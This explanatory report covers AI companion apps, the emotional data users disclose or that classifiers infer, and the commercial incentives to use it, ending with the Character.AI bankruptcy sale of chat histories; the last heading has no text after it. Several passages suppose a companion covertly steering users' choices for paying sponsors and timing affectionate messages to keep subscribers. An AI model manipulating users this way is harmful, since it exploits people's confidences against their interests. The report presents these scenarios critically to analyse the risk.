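# Emotional data as a commercial resource: how AI companions could steer users' choices for advertisers and other operators

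## What is an AI companion, and what counts as emotional data?

An AI companion is a chatbot that maintains a personal relationship with its user over many sessions. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed for this purpose and let the user talk to a character with a name and a personality. Some people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. Users tell companions about their moods, fears, health and relationships, and the company that runs the companion stores much of what users write.

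Those records may be commercially useful because advertisers pay to influence what people buy, and a company that knows what a person feels, and why, may be able to sell advertisers that influence. A companion steers its user when a commercial interest changes what it says and so shifts the user's choices in favour of the company or an advertiser. For example, suggesting a weekend away to a user who describes a break-up may be ordinary advice, but it is steering if the companion suggests it because a hotel chain has paid.

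### What makes a system a companion

Marketing is a poor guide to which systems are AI companions, and lawmakers define them by function instead. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), New York's companion law covers a system that keeps information across sessions to personalise the conversation, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. California's definition is looser and covers any system with humanlike responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Both states exempt customer service bots.

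Most companions also have a persona. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes them as digital personas that show empathy and ask users personal questions unprompted. They run on a large language model, a program that generates replies from patterns in huge amounts of text. The company adds a character description, a memory store, and humanlike cues such as typing indicators or an "um" in the synthetic voice. *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) reports that one Replika user mentioned a friend was coming to stay for a few days, and six weeks later the bot asked whether the friend had got home safely.

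General assistants now have many of the same features. The Congressional Research Service notes in *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) that these assistants reply in a conversational tone, can recall earlier exchanges, and often do not avoid emotional or intimate subjects. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika for help with writing.

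People often come to use an AI as a companion without setting out to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. One such exchange hardly makes a relationship, but repeated ones seem to change people's habits. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. The experiment measured stated preferences, which may differ from what people go on to do.

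Knowing that a listener is a program does not stop people from confiding in it. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) recounts that in the 1960s, the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, asked him to leave the room while she used it, although she knew it was a program.

### How many people use AI this way

The American and British surveys in the table below report shares from 4% to 33%, largely because researchers counted different things. The American surveys are *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a national panel for the Pew Research Center, and *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), which reports a poll by Elon University and the polling firm YouGov. The British surveys are the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI)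 and *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) from the Oxford Internet Institute. A 2025 global survey cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found a far higher share, with 70.5% of respondents having used AI for emotional support.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
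| Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Using AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement | 27% |
| AISI | 2,028 UK adults | Using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
| Enock and Margetts | Weekly chatbot users among 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Seeking personal or emotional support at least occasionally | 31% |
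| Enock and Margetts | All 2,002 adults | Ever having tried a companion such as Replika | 20% |

Elon's 27% is the figure most likely to mislead, because someone who asked ChatGPT for a funny poem could qualify. Shimabukuro (2026), reviewing the poll, points out that the Center does not disclose how many people qualified on amusement alone. The more specific answers are more useful. Of the people who qualified, 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their mind with a chatbot and 20% had used one when lonely. Multiplying by 27% gives roughly 9% and 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 10% and 4%, so the two American surveys agree much better than their headline figures suggest.

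Self-reports can also understate how much people use AI for companionship. In work published in August 2026, Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated their chats. According to Shimabukuro, under 12% of those surveyed said they used Character.AI mainly for companionship, but users looked for emotional or social support in over 80% of the chats they donated. People who donate their chats may be unusual, but the gap is wide.

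Enock and Margetts's figure of 20% for AI companion use in Britain is probably too high for the country as a whole. They recruited through an online research panel, and 93% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 Ipsos study that they cite. Nearly a third of the respondents who had tried a companion had done so only once or twice.

One in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Survey results for teenagers depend even more on the wording of the question than those for adults. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites one US survey in which 52% of teenagers regularly used AI for companionship and another in which 13% used it for emotional support.

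Most of this use takes place on general assistants. In the Elon poll, 83% of the people who qualified had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that among the British adults in AISI's survey who had turned to AI for company or support, 68% had used a general assistant and 5% a purpose-built companion. The dedicated apps are still large. Character.AI claimed over 20 million monthly users in 2025, and Replika's maker claimed more than 40 million users in total, which may include people who stopped using it long ago.

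### Three kinds of emotional data

Emotional data includes what users disclose about their feelings, what software infers about them, and the record of which messages move them.

The simplest kind of emotional data is what users disclose. The Elon pollsters asked people what they tell chatbots but usually keep from others. One respondent talks to a chatbot about depression but said, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." Another writes to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over how often they should be intimate, a subject the respondent never raises with friends.

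Companion software can infer feelings that the user may never have named. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie explains that the software picks up emotional signals from word choice and sentence structure and uses them to comfort a sad user or praise an elated one. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a patient who asks for help preparing questions for a doctor may reveal anxiety. Software could label that patient as anxious about their health even if the patient never wrote that, and the label could stay on file even if it is wrong.

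The record of what influences a user comes from pairing each message the companion sent with what the user did next. For example, a user might ignore a recommendation when it comes with statistics but follow it when the companion mentions her daughter. A system that stored enough of these pairs could estimate which approach works on her, even if she doesn't know it herself. She could stop talking about her daughter, but she has no comparable way to withhold her reactions. Shi and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to measure time spent, message volume and return visits. These measurements could be used to build such a record, but they don't amount to one, because a company can tune its product on averages across all users without working out what persuades any one of them.

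Search and browsing histories also reveal feelings, but an analyst has to guess at them. A search for divorce lawyers may come from a frightened spouse, a worried sister or a law student. A companion user is more likely to write that she is frightened because her husband moved out on Sunday and she cannot pay the rent alone. She has stated the feeling, its cause and the practical problem, and the companion can ask about anything she leaves out. In the Elon poll, 73% of respondents said they were open and honest with AI, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. Only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private, so some people evidently confide despite their doubts.

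An analyst can misread even plain words, because the user may be playing a role. In the same poll, 17% had used AI to role-play situations they might face. A user who is rehearsing a painful conversation, or playing a widow in a story, produces text that looks much like a confession.

### Who has a stake in the conversation

To the user, a companion chat looks like a conversation between two. Several other parties can have an interest in how it goes.

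The operator is the company or person that deploys the companion and sets its instructions. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model. OpenAI is both operator and developer of ChatGPT, but often the two are different companies. For example, Snap is the operator of Snapchat's My AI, which Figueroa discusses, and OpenAI is the developer because My AI runs on a GPT model. A sponsor is an outside party, usually an advertiser, that pays the operator to influence users.

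Other parties fit none of these roles. Users of Character.AI have created more than 18 million characters, so a stranger may have written the persona that someone confides in. According to the Congressional Research Service, the mental-health chatbot Woebot no longer offers individual accounts, and people reach it through a health provider, an employer or another partner. An employer that pays for such a service may only want healthy staff, but it would also have reasons to be curious about what employees tell the chatbot.

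A conflict of interest exists when someone who advises one person has a reason to favour another. A financial adviser who earns commission on certain funds has one even if every recommendation so far has been sound. Companion users face the same problem, and many of them treat the companion as on their side. In the Elon poll, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, though one sceptical respondent thought it does not care about people but is good at making them feel that it does, which is "what it is paid to do". In the same poll, 46% had complete or a lot of trust in AI's information and advice, and about four in ten had used it to think through major financial questions, such as investments and big purchases.

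Operators can get their money from several sources. Subscriptions give the operator a reason to please subscribers, but also to keep them talking, and 27% of the Elon respondents thought their bot at times wanted to do this. Where the service is free, as it is for the great majority of companion users, someone else has to cover the cost. If a sponsor covers it, the sponsor gains an interest in the companion's advice, and the user may not know the sponsor exists.

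### System prompts and two kinds of advertising

The operator's most direct means of control is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software typically puts together one long text. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the persona and the rules, followed sometimes by notes from the memory store, and then by the recent conversation and the new message. The model generates its reply from the whole text, but the user normally sees only the conversation.

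An operator that wanted to promote a sleeping aid could add one sentence to the system prompt telling the model to recommend the product to anyone who complains of lying awake. The change would require no retraining and could take effect with the next reply. The recommendation would look like a friendly suggestion to the user.

Operators can also show ads that are separate from the companion's own words. Contextual advertising is based only on the current conversation. If a user writes that she has not slept since her mother's funeral, an ad for a sleep app might appear beneath the reply. Profile-based advertising draws on a stored record of the person. The same user might see a travel offer three weeks later, on a Sunday evening, because her record shows that she feels worst and spends most on Sundays. Contextual advertising in chats is already a business. Rijo names Kontext, which raised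 money in 2025 to place such ads in generative AI apps.

On an ordinary website, contextual advertising is the more private method because an article about insomnia reveals little about its reader. But a companion chat about insomnia contains the user's own account of why she cannot sleep. If the software has also added stored notes from last month to the conversation, an ad chosen from "the current conversation alone" also draws on her stored history.

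## How does software infer what a user feels?

An operator's software infers feelings from text by giving a user's message to a model, which returns an answer or a score for each emotional state on a list. The results are often wrong about individuals, though they seem to improve when people write openly about things that matter to them. Even an inaccurate detector can pick out a group of users who are much more likely than average to be distressed.

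### From a message to a score

Suppose a user writes to her companion, "It's so quiet here since he left." An operator could pass the message to a small model whose only task is to label emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) used such a model on more than 30,000 companion chats that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. The model scores each message from 0 to 1 on 28 labels, including sadness, love and neutral. Her message might score 0.7 for sadness and 0.1 for love.

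A message about a quiet house can be ambiguous on its own. If the user had complained for weeks about a noisy lodger, the quiet is probably a relief. An operator can deal with this by giving a large language model the earlier messages too and asking a question in ordinary words, such as whether the user is lonely. To find out something new, such as which users are worried about money, the operator only has to write another question.

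### The classifiers that OpenAI and MIT ran on ChatGPT

The most detailed public example comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The study used 25 classifiers, each of which is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five cover a whole conversation and check whether it suggests loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are narrower, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the assistant has used a pet name. To save computing, the system ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had returned yes.

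The researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the conversations. For the study they kept only the labels, linked to an internal identifier for each user. They could then calculate what share of a person's conversations triggered each classifier, and whether that share was rising or falling from day to day.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small share of users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most of whom rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An operator with the same labels could sort its users by them to find the most emotionally involved. OpenAI did this work to study well-being, but it has published the classifier prompts, so other operators can use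 them for other purposes.

The labels seem to reflect something real about users. People who told the researchers they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. So did people who were lonelier at the start of the 28-day experiment with 981 ChatGPT users, which OpenAI and MIT also ran together. But Phang and colleagues had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and they present the results as descriptive statistics, not as precise readings of individual conversations. When the system checks every message, long conversations are more likely to be mislabeled, because one false alarm marks the whole conversation.

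For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They used a language model to separate conversations in which people express themselves from those in which they ask for information or delegate a task. Over three years, the share that the model labelled as expressive rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more in every country.

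One of the researchers then labelled 194 conversations by hand. The model had flagged 78% of those the researcher judged expressive, but the researcher agreed with only 35% of its flags. Many of the false positives were requests for help in which the user also disclosed something personal. These count as errors in a study of why people use ChatGPT, but an advertiser might still want the personal information.

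### From scores to a lasting record

A score describes one moment. It becomes more informative when the operator averages it with earlier scores and links it to facts the system has stored about the user.

ChatGPT already saves such facts, mostly without being asked. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in the same four countries. In 95% of cases, the message just before the entry contained no request to remember anything. They searched for requests by keyword, so they may have missed unusual wordings. When they tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always show a notice that it had updated its memory.

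Saving a fact can also change its meaning. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT turned questions about temporary symptoms into descriptions of ongoing conditions. One saved entry, with identifying details altered, reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough". Other entries recorded treatment for opioid addiction and a disconnected electricity supply. Feelings could be recorded in the same way, so that a user who had one bad week could still be listed as an anxious person months later.

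These entries come from an older version of ChatGPT's memory and contain facts about users, not emotion scores. An operator that had both could link them through the user's account. The record for the woman in the quiet house might then show that she separated in March, lives alone, and triggered the loneliness classifier in 60% of last month's chats, mostly after 10 p.m.

### How accurate are the labels?

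Accuracy depends on who decides the right answer, which in most benchmarks is an outside reader. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on three sets of dialogue, two of them from the sitcom *Friends*. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaged across emotions, the models scored between 0.23 and 0.52. They did best on neutral lines and badly on fear and disgust, and fear is presumably one of the emotions an operator would most want to detect.

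Some of those errors reflect disagreement among people about the right label. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel a sample of lines, and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. At least four of the five agreed in only 35% of cases. When the researchers accepted any label that a human had chosen, the accuracy of eight models ranged from 70% to 97%. This standard is generous, because five people can easily choose three different labels for one line, and there were only six or seven to choose from.

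A stricter test is to ask the writers what they felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 American social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Five language models from 2024 then labelled the same posts, and the researchers took the majority answer. On average across emotions, 38% of the models' labels matched the writer's, and the models found half of the labels the writer had chosen. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer did worse, finding only 29%. Newer models may well do better.

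Personality is harder to infer than emotion. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman had language models rate the personalities of 518 adults from interviews about their recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the ratings with personality questionnaires the adults had filled in. The highest correlation for any of the five main traits was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models gave very similar ratings when the researchers repeated the test, so an operator could easily mistake a stable profile for an accurate one.

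A companion can also ask questions. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes a chatbot that holds 20 short conversations with a person. A separate model then rates the person's personality from the transcripts. The chatbot is instructed not to explain the assessment or mention the traits. An operator could spread similar questions through weeks of small talk.

Without such questions, one conversation may reveal little about a person's background. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked the language model Kimi K2.6 to infer seven characteristics, such as age, religion and education, from single conversations. Gender and English proficiency were the only two on which it did better than always guessing the most common answer. This is weaker evidence about companions, which may have hundreds of conversations to draw on and whose users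 often mention their age or job outright.

### Voice, face and the objection from emotion science

Software can also try to infer emotion from a person's voice or appearance. The best-known objection is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research on faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, which concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to feelings. People often do not scowl when angry, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Even when software detects a scowl correctly, the operator may therefore learn little about the person's mood.

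Voice has a similar problem. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for emotion, then tested them on unscripted monologues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the voice model's predictions of how calm or excited the speakers were scored 0.48 against outside listeners' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. Learning how people sound to others was almost no help in predicting how they said they felt. The models did better on acted dialogues, where the speakers had rated themselves while watching the recordings.

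The objection is much weaker when people describe their own feelings in words, because the software only has to recognise the statement. The results of El-Tawil and colleagues fit this. Across all the monologues, the software's estimates of how positive or negative the speakers felt had an agreement of about 0.3 at best with the speakers' own ratings. When a language model read the transcripts, agreement was 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues and nearly zero for the least significant. This finding is tentative, because a language model also decided which monologues were significant. But people tell companions a great deal that is personally significant, so companion chats may be among the easier texts to read for emotion.

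Software can still misread text when it has to infer an unstated feeling from a curt reply or a joke. Role-play is also hard to detect. The OpenAI prompts tell the model to ignore fiction that a user wants help writing, but a companion chat may contain no such request to show where the story begins.

Some AI companions collect data other than text from which software could infer emotions. In *Smoke Screens and Scapegoats* (2024), Piispanen, Myllyviita and colleagues read Replika's privacy policy and found that the company collects voice messages and photos, as well as face and head movements for augmented reality and selfie filters. Collecting this data is different from inferring emotions from it. European law specifically regulates inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices.

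### Why an inaccurate detector can still be useful

Suppose that 5% of messages come from distressed users. A detector flags 90% of those messages (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of the messages from everyone else (its specificity). For 1,000 messages, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From distressed users | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| From other users | 95 | 855 | 950 |
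| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged messages, or about 32%, come from distressed users. The detector is right 90% of the time for both groups, but users who aren't distressed are so much more numerous that their false alarms outnumber the correct flags.

An advertiser can tolerate far more error. If it placed 140 ads at random, about 7 would reach distressed users, compared with 45 if it placed them next to the flagged messages. Flagged users are more than six times as likely to be distressed as the average user, and the other 95 ads cost no more than any ordinary ad that misses its target. An operator could instead use the flag to withhold ads, which would keep them away from 45 of the 50 messages from distressed users but lose 95 other chances to advertise.

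Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested a classifier with a precision of 35%, close to the 32% in the example, so these numbers are plausible. The classifier flags about a fifth of recent conversations. If its error rates hold for recent conversations, roughly 9% of them are actually expressive, and a flagged conversation is about four times as likely as average to be expressive.

Repeated observation can make the estimate more accurate. In the example, if two messages from the same user both trigger the detector and its errors are independent, the chance that the user is distressed rises from 32% to 81%. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Someone who writes gloomy fiction with a companion every night could trigger the detector every night, and combining the results would make the operator more confident in the same mistake.

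## Why is emotional data worth money?

Emotional data is worth money to an operator if it helps the operator earn more. An operator can earn from subscriptions and paid extras, advertising, charging different users different prices, training models on conversations, and selling the data or the whole company. Keeping users talking for longer can help with most of these. Companies already earn money in several of these ways, but there is much less public evidence that they use individual users' feelings to do it. Operators have a strong incentive to try, because most companion users pay nothing and every reply costs money to generate.

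### What companion apps earn

The most detailed figures for the category come from Appfigures, a firm that estimates what apps earn through Apple's and Google's stores. Rijo traces them to data that Appfigures gave the news site TechCrunch in August 2025. *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (Ariel, 2025), written for Appfigures, gives an estimate for Character.AI alone. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports revenue for one quarter of 2026. The share of users who subscribe comes from Deepsee.io, which checks the quality of advertising space.

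| What the figure covers | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on companion apps up to July 2025 | $221 million, from about 220 million downloads | Appfigures, reported by Rijo |
| Spending in the first half of 2025 | $82 million, up 64% on a year earlier | Appfigures, reported by Rijo |
| Revenue per download | $0.52 in 2024, $1.18 in 2025 | Appfigures, reported by Rijo |
| Character.AI's app revenue from release to October 2025, after store fees | $11.5 million, from 57 million downloads | Appfigures, reported by Ariel |
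| Mobile revenue of companion apps, first quarter of 2026 | $150 million | PYMNTS |
| Revenue of romantic and adult apps alone, first half of 2026 | $162.8 million, from 214 apps | Rijo |
| Users who subscribe | Under 5% | Deepsee.io, reported by Rijo |

Character.AI's paid plan costs $9.99 a month, or about $120 a year. An app with that price would earn roughly $1.18 per download if one downloader in a hundred paid for a year and the rest paid nothing. Ariel estimates that Character.AI had earned only about 20 cents per download, excluding payments on Character.AI's website. The 2025 and 2026 figures may not cover the same apps, so they are a poor basis for calculating growth.

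The subscription figure has the weakest support. Deepsee.io studied the store listings of 4,346 companion apps, and a listing does not show how many users pay. PPC Land, a digital advertising trade news site, repeats the figure in its account of the study without giving a source. Still, the low revenue per download makes it plausible that few users subscribe.

Rijo reports that the money is also unevenly spread, with the top 10% of apps taking 89% of the revenue. If that split held for the whole $221 million, the other 300 or so apps Appfigures counted earned an average of about $80,000 each.

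### Why operators turn to advertising

Character.AI spent more on computing than it earned. According to PYMNTS, the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue was a little over $5.3 million. If that revenue figure was from its best month rather than a typical one, the shortfall was larger. Legal costs added to the losses, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without them.

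An operator in this position can persuade more users to pay, make replies cheaper to generate, or find someone else to cover the cost. Koebler writes that Character.AI tried to cut costs by making its product worse, and that this did not work. Advertising lets operators earn money from the large majority of users who never subscribe. PPC Land reports that advertising pays for the free versions of companion apps, and describes the pressure to advertise as structural. EMARKETER, a market research firm, expects more companion platforms to turn to ads because they have few other ways to earn money.

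Advertisers have reasons to hesitate, however. EMARKETER advises them to invest only in platforms that have emotional safety systems and disclose what data they collect and how they shape their characters' personalities. Deepsee.io found that 60% of the companion apps it studied had age ratings that allow minors. It also found a "girlfriend" app whose technical identifier belonged to a QR-code scanner, so a company buying ad space automatically might not know what kind of app its ads would appear in. According to PPC Land, EMARKETER forecasts that more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 will go to ads next to AI content rather than inside chats.

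These doubts probably lower the price of ad space in companion apps. They may also make operators more tempted to use emotional data, because an operator that struggles to sell ordinary ad space could offer advertisers something few other sellers have.

### Why subscriptions do not remove the conflict

Subscriptions provide income without a sponsor, but the operator still benefits if subscribers find it hard to leave, and subscribers to AI apps tend to leave early. Računalniške novice's *UI apps bring in more money, but users abandon them faster* (2026) reports an analysis by RevenueCat, whose software manages subscriptions for more than 75,000 developers. Annual subscribers to AI apps cancelled about 30% faster than subscribers to other apps. The analysis covers all kinds of AI apps, and companion users may be more loyal than people who pay for a photo editor.

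Emotional data could help an operator keep subscribers. Suppose a user's messages have become shorter and she has stopped mentioning her divorce. The operator's software might classify her as needing the companion less, and have it send her an affectionate message two days before her subscription renews. She may be glad to get the message, but the operator would have timed it for the renewal, possibly in response to signs that she was getting better.

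A flat fee gives the operator one reason to limit use. Someone who talks to a companion for five hours a day costs far more to serve than someone who talks for five minutes, but both pay $9.99. The operator therefore wants a long relationship more than long conversations. An operator that shows ads also benefits from long conversations, because it can place more ads in them, if each ad earns more than the replies around it cost. Long conversations can also help an operator sell extras such as virtual gifts or additional images, which it can offer when a user feels closest to the character.

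According to PPC Land, Deepsee.io describes AI companions as products designed so that a session never really ends, with commercial success measured by how deep the relationship is and how long it lasts. This is evidence of how companies design their apps, but showing that they time offers or messages according to individual users' feelings would require evidence from inside the companies.

### What an advertiser might pay

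Advertisers could earn more from the same number of ad views if they knew how users felt. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 views of an ad lead to a purchase, and that each sale earns the advertiser $20 before the cost of the ad. A thousand views then bring in $200. If the operator shows the ad only to users in a particular emotional state and purchases rise to 15 per thousand views, they bring in $300. The knowledge is worth up to $100 per thousand views to the advertiser, who could pay that much extra and be no worse off. The operator's share of that $100 depends on how many other advertisers want the same users.

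Knowledge of users' emotions is worth less if the software that detects them makes mistakes. In the previous section's example, distressed users sent 5% of all messages but 32% of the messages the detector flagged. If distressed users make 15 purchases per thousand ad views and everyone else makes 10, ads placed at random would lead to about 10.25 purchases per thousand views, and ads placed next to flagged messages to about 11.6. At $20 per purchase, the difference is worth about $27 per thousand views. If a second, independent flag raised the share of distressed users to 81%, the difference would be worth about $76. An operator that sells such targeting therefore has a financial reason to analyse its users more closely.

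The calculation is also valid only if the ad caused the extra purchases. Lonely people might order more takeaway meals than others whether or not they see an ad. An operator could then point to high sales among its lonely users, while the advertiser paid for orders it would have received anyway. To find out whether the ad increased sales, the advertiser would have to show it to a randomly chosen group of lonely users, withhold it from the rest, and compare how much the two groups bought.

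### Selling moods before companions

Advertisers' interest in moods is older than AI companions. In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document by Facebook executives in Australia. The document described how the company could use posts, photos and other activity to work out when users as young as 14 felt "insecure" or "worthless", and when young people needed "a confidence boost".

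Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the work to target ads. It also admitted the research had not gone through its usual review. The document suggests that Facebook staff expected advertisers to find such knowledge valuable, but it does not show that any advertiser bought it.

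The *New York Times* sold advertisers space next to articles that a model predicted would produce a particular feeling. To build the system, called Project Feels, the newspaper asked more than a thousand readers how articles made them feel and trained the model on their answers. The *Times* said in 2018 that ads did significantly better on articles that scored highly for emotions such as love, sadness and fear. The Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, reported in 2019 that the system had produced about 50 campaigns and more than 30 million ad views.

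The *Times* was selling the service, so it had an interest in reporting good results. Articles about love or fear may also attract different readers from articles about tax policy, which could affect how many people click. The newspaper predicted how an article would make readers in general feel, whereas a companion operator can use what one user has just said about her day. That could make targeting more precise, though the results of Project Feels cannot show by how much.

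### Personalised prices and model training

An operator could use emotional data to decide what to charge each user. For example, a user whose partner has just left might pay $20 for a month with a companion that others get for $9.99. The operator could do this without raising the official price, by offering discounts to everyone except the users who seemed most attached. This is technically simple, but it has not been documented for AI companions.

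Training on users' conversations is better documented. *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem* (Brigham) identified 489 companion apps and examined 30 in detail. Developers reported using interactions and photos to train AI models, and collecting or sharing data about what users did in the app. Because conversations contain users' reactions, a developer can train the model to give more of the replies that keep people talking. This may make the companion more comforting or harder to leave, and a developer that measures only how long people talk cannot tell which.

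Investors have seen value in users' chats. According to Futurism, Character.AI and its backers once promoted the company as a "closed-loop" AI maker, meaning it could use its chats to keep improving its own models. After a $2.7 billion deal in 2024 in which Google rehired its founders, the company began to move away from building models and came to rely on open-source ones. That weakened the argument for its high valuation, although an operator can also use its users' chats to adjust an open-source model.

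### The sale of Character.AI

When an operator fails, its users' conversations can become part of what it sells to pay its debts. Character.AI, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company had faced lawsuits from families who claimed that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform.

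*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, free of other parties' claims. Disney made the opening bid for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Other bidders could bid for the platform, along with its users' accounts and chat histories.

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia soon asked the court to protect users' privacy and safety by attaching nine conditions to any sale. The company's 48-page draft contract for the remaining assets contained none of them, Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

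On 23 November, 42 attorneys general formally objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports that the data for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, in some cases with characters that posed as therapists or physicians. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address. The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, so a buyer would get some of the company's judgements about people as well as what they had written.

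Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The attorneys general argued that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore that policy, refuse users' requests to delete their data, and pass the data to a new owner without telling anyone. They also objected that nobody outside the company could tell who was behind the leading bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its offer as the starting bid. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and to require that any sale exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

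Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid that Character.AI put at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. Disney won its licence and certain legal claims for $20 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the owner of Smirks and Pangs as Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

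Character.AI set out its plans for users' data in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' information will move with the platform to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, so that they keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not move. Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service and has committed to maintaining the same privacy standards.

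Leaving out minors' data meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, but the exclusion may be incomplete. PPC Land reports that in a 2026 test of Character.AI's Android app, Deepsee.io used a device that the app had just restricted as a minor's and got full access within minutes by creating a new account with an adult birthdate. Unless the company has another way to identify teenagers who lied about their age, their chats will go to the buyer with the adults' data. The company announced a general commitment to adults' privacy but no specific limits on using their data for advertising, model training or resale.

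The price, about $1.50 for each of the 21 million US accounts, is weak evidence of what the conversations are worth, because it also covers the brand, the apps, the AI models and the accounts of users in other countries. A buyer that wants to run the service also needs the chat histories to keep its existing users, even if it never analyses those histories for anything else. In early December 2026, the sale still needed the court's approval. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

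## What do companies do with companion conversations now?

OpenAI and Microsoft use conversations to choose ads in ChatGPT and Copilot, and Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI bars ads from conversations in which a user seems lonely, grieving or unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. Outsiders know much less about what dedicated companion apps do with conversations, and no public investigation appears to have found a companion secretly steering its users for an outside sponsor.

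### ChatGPT's advertising business

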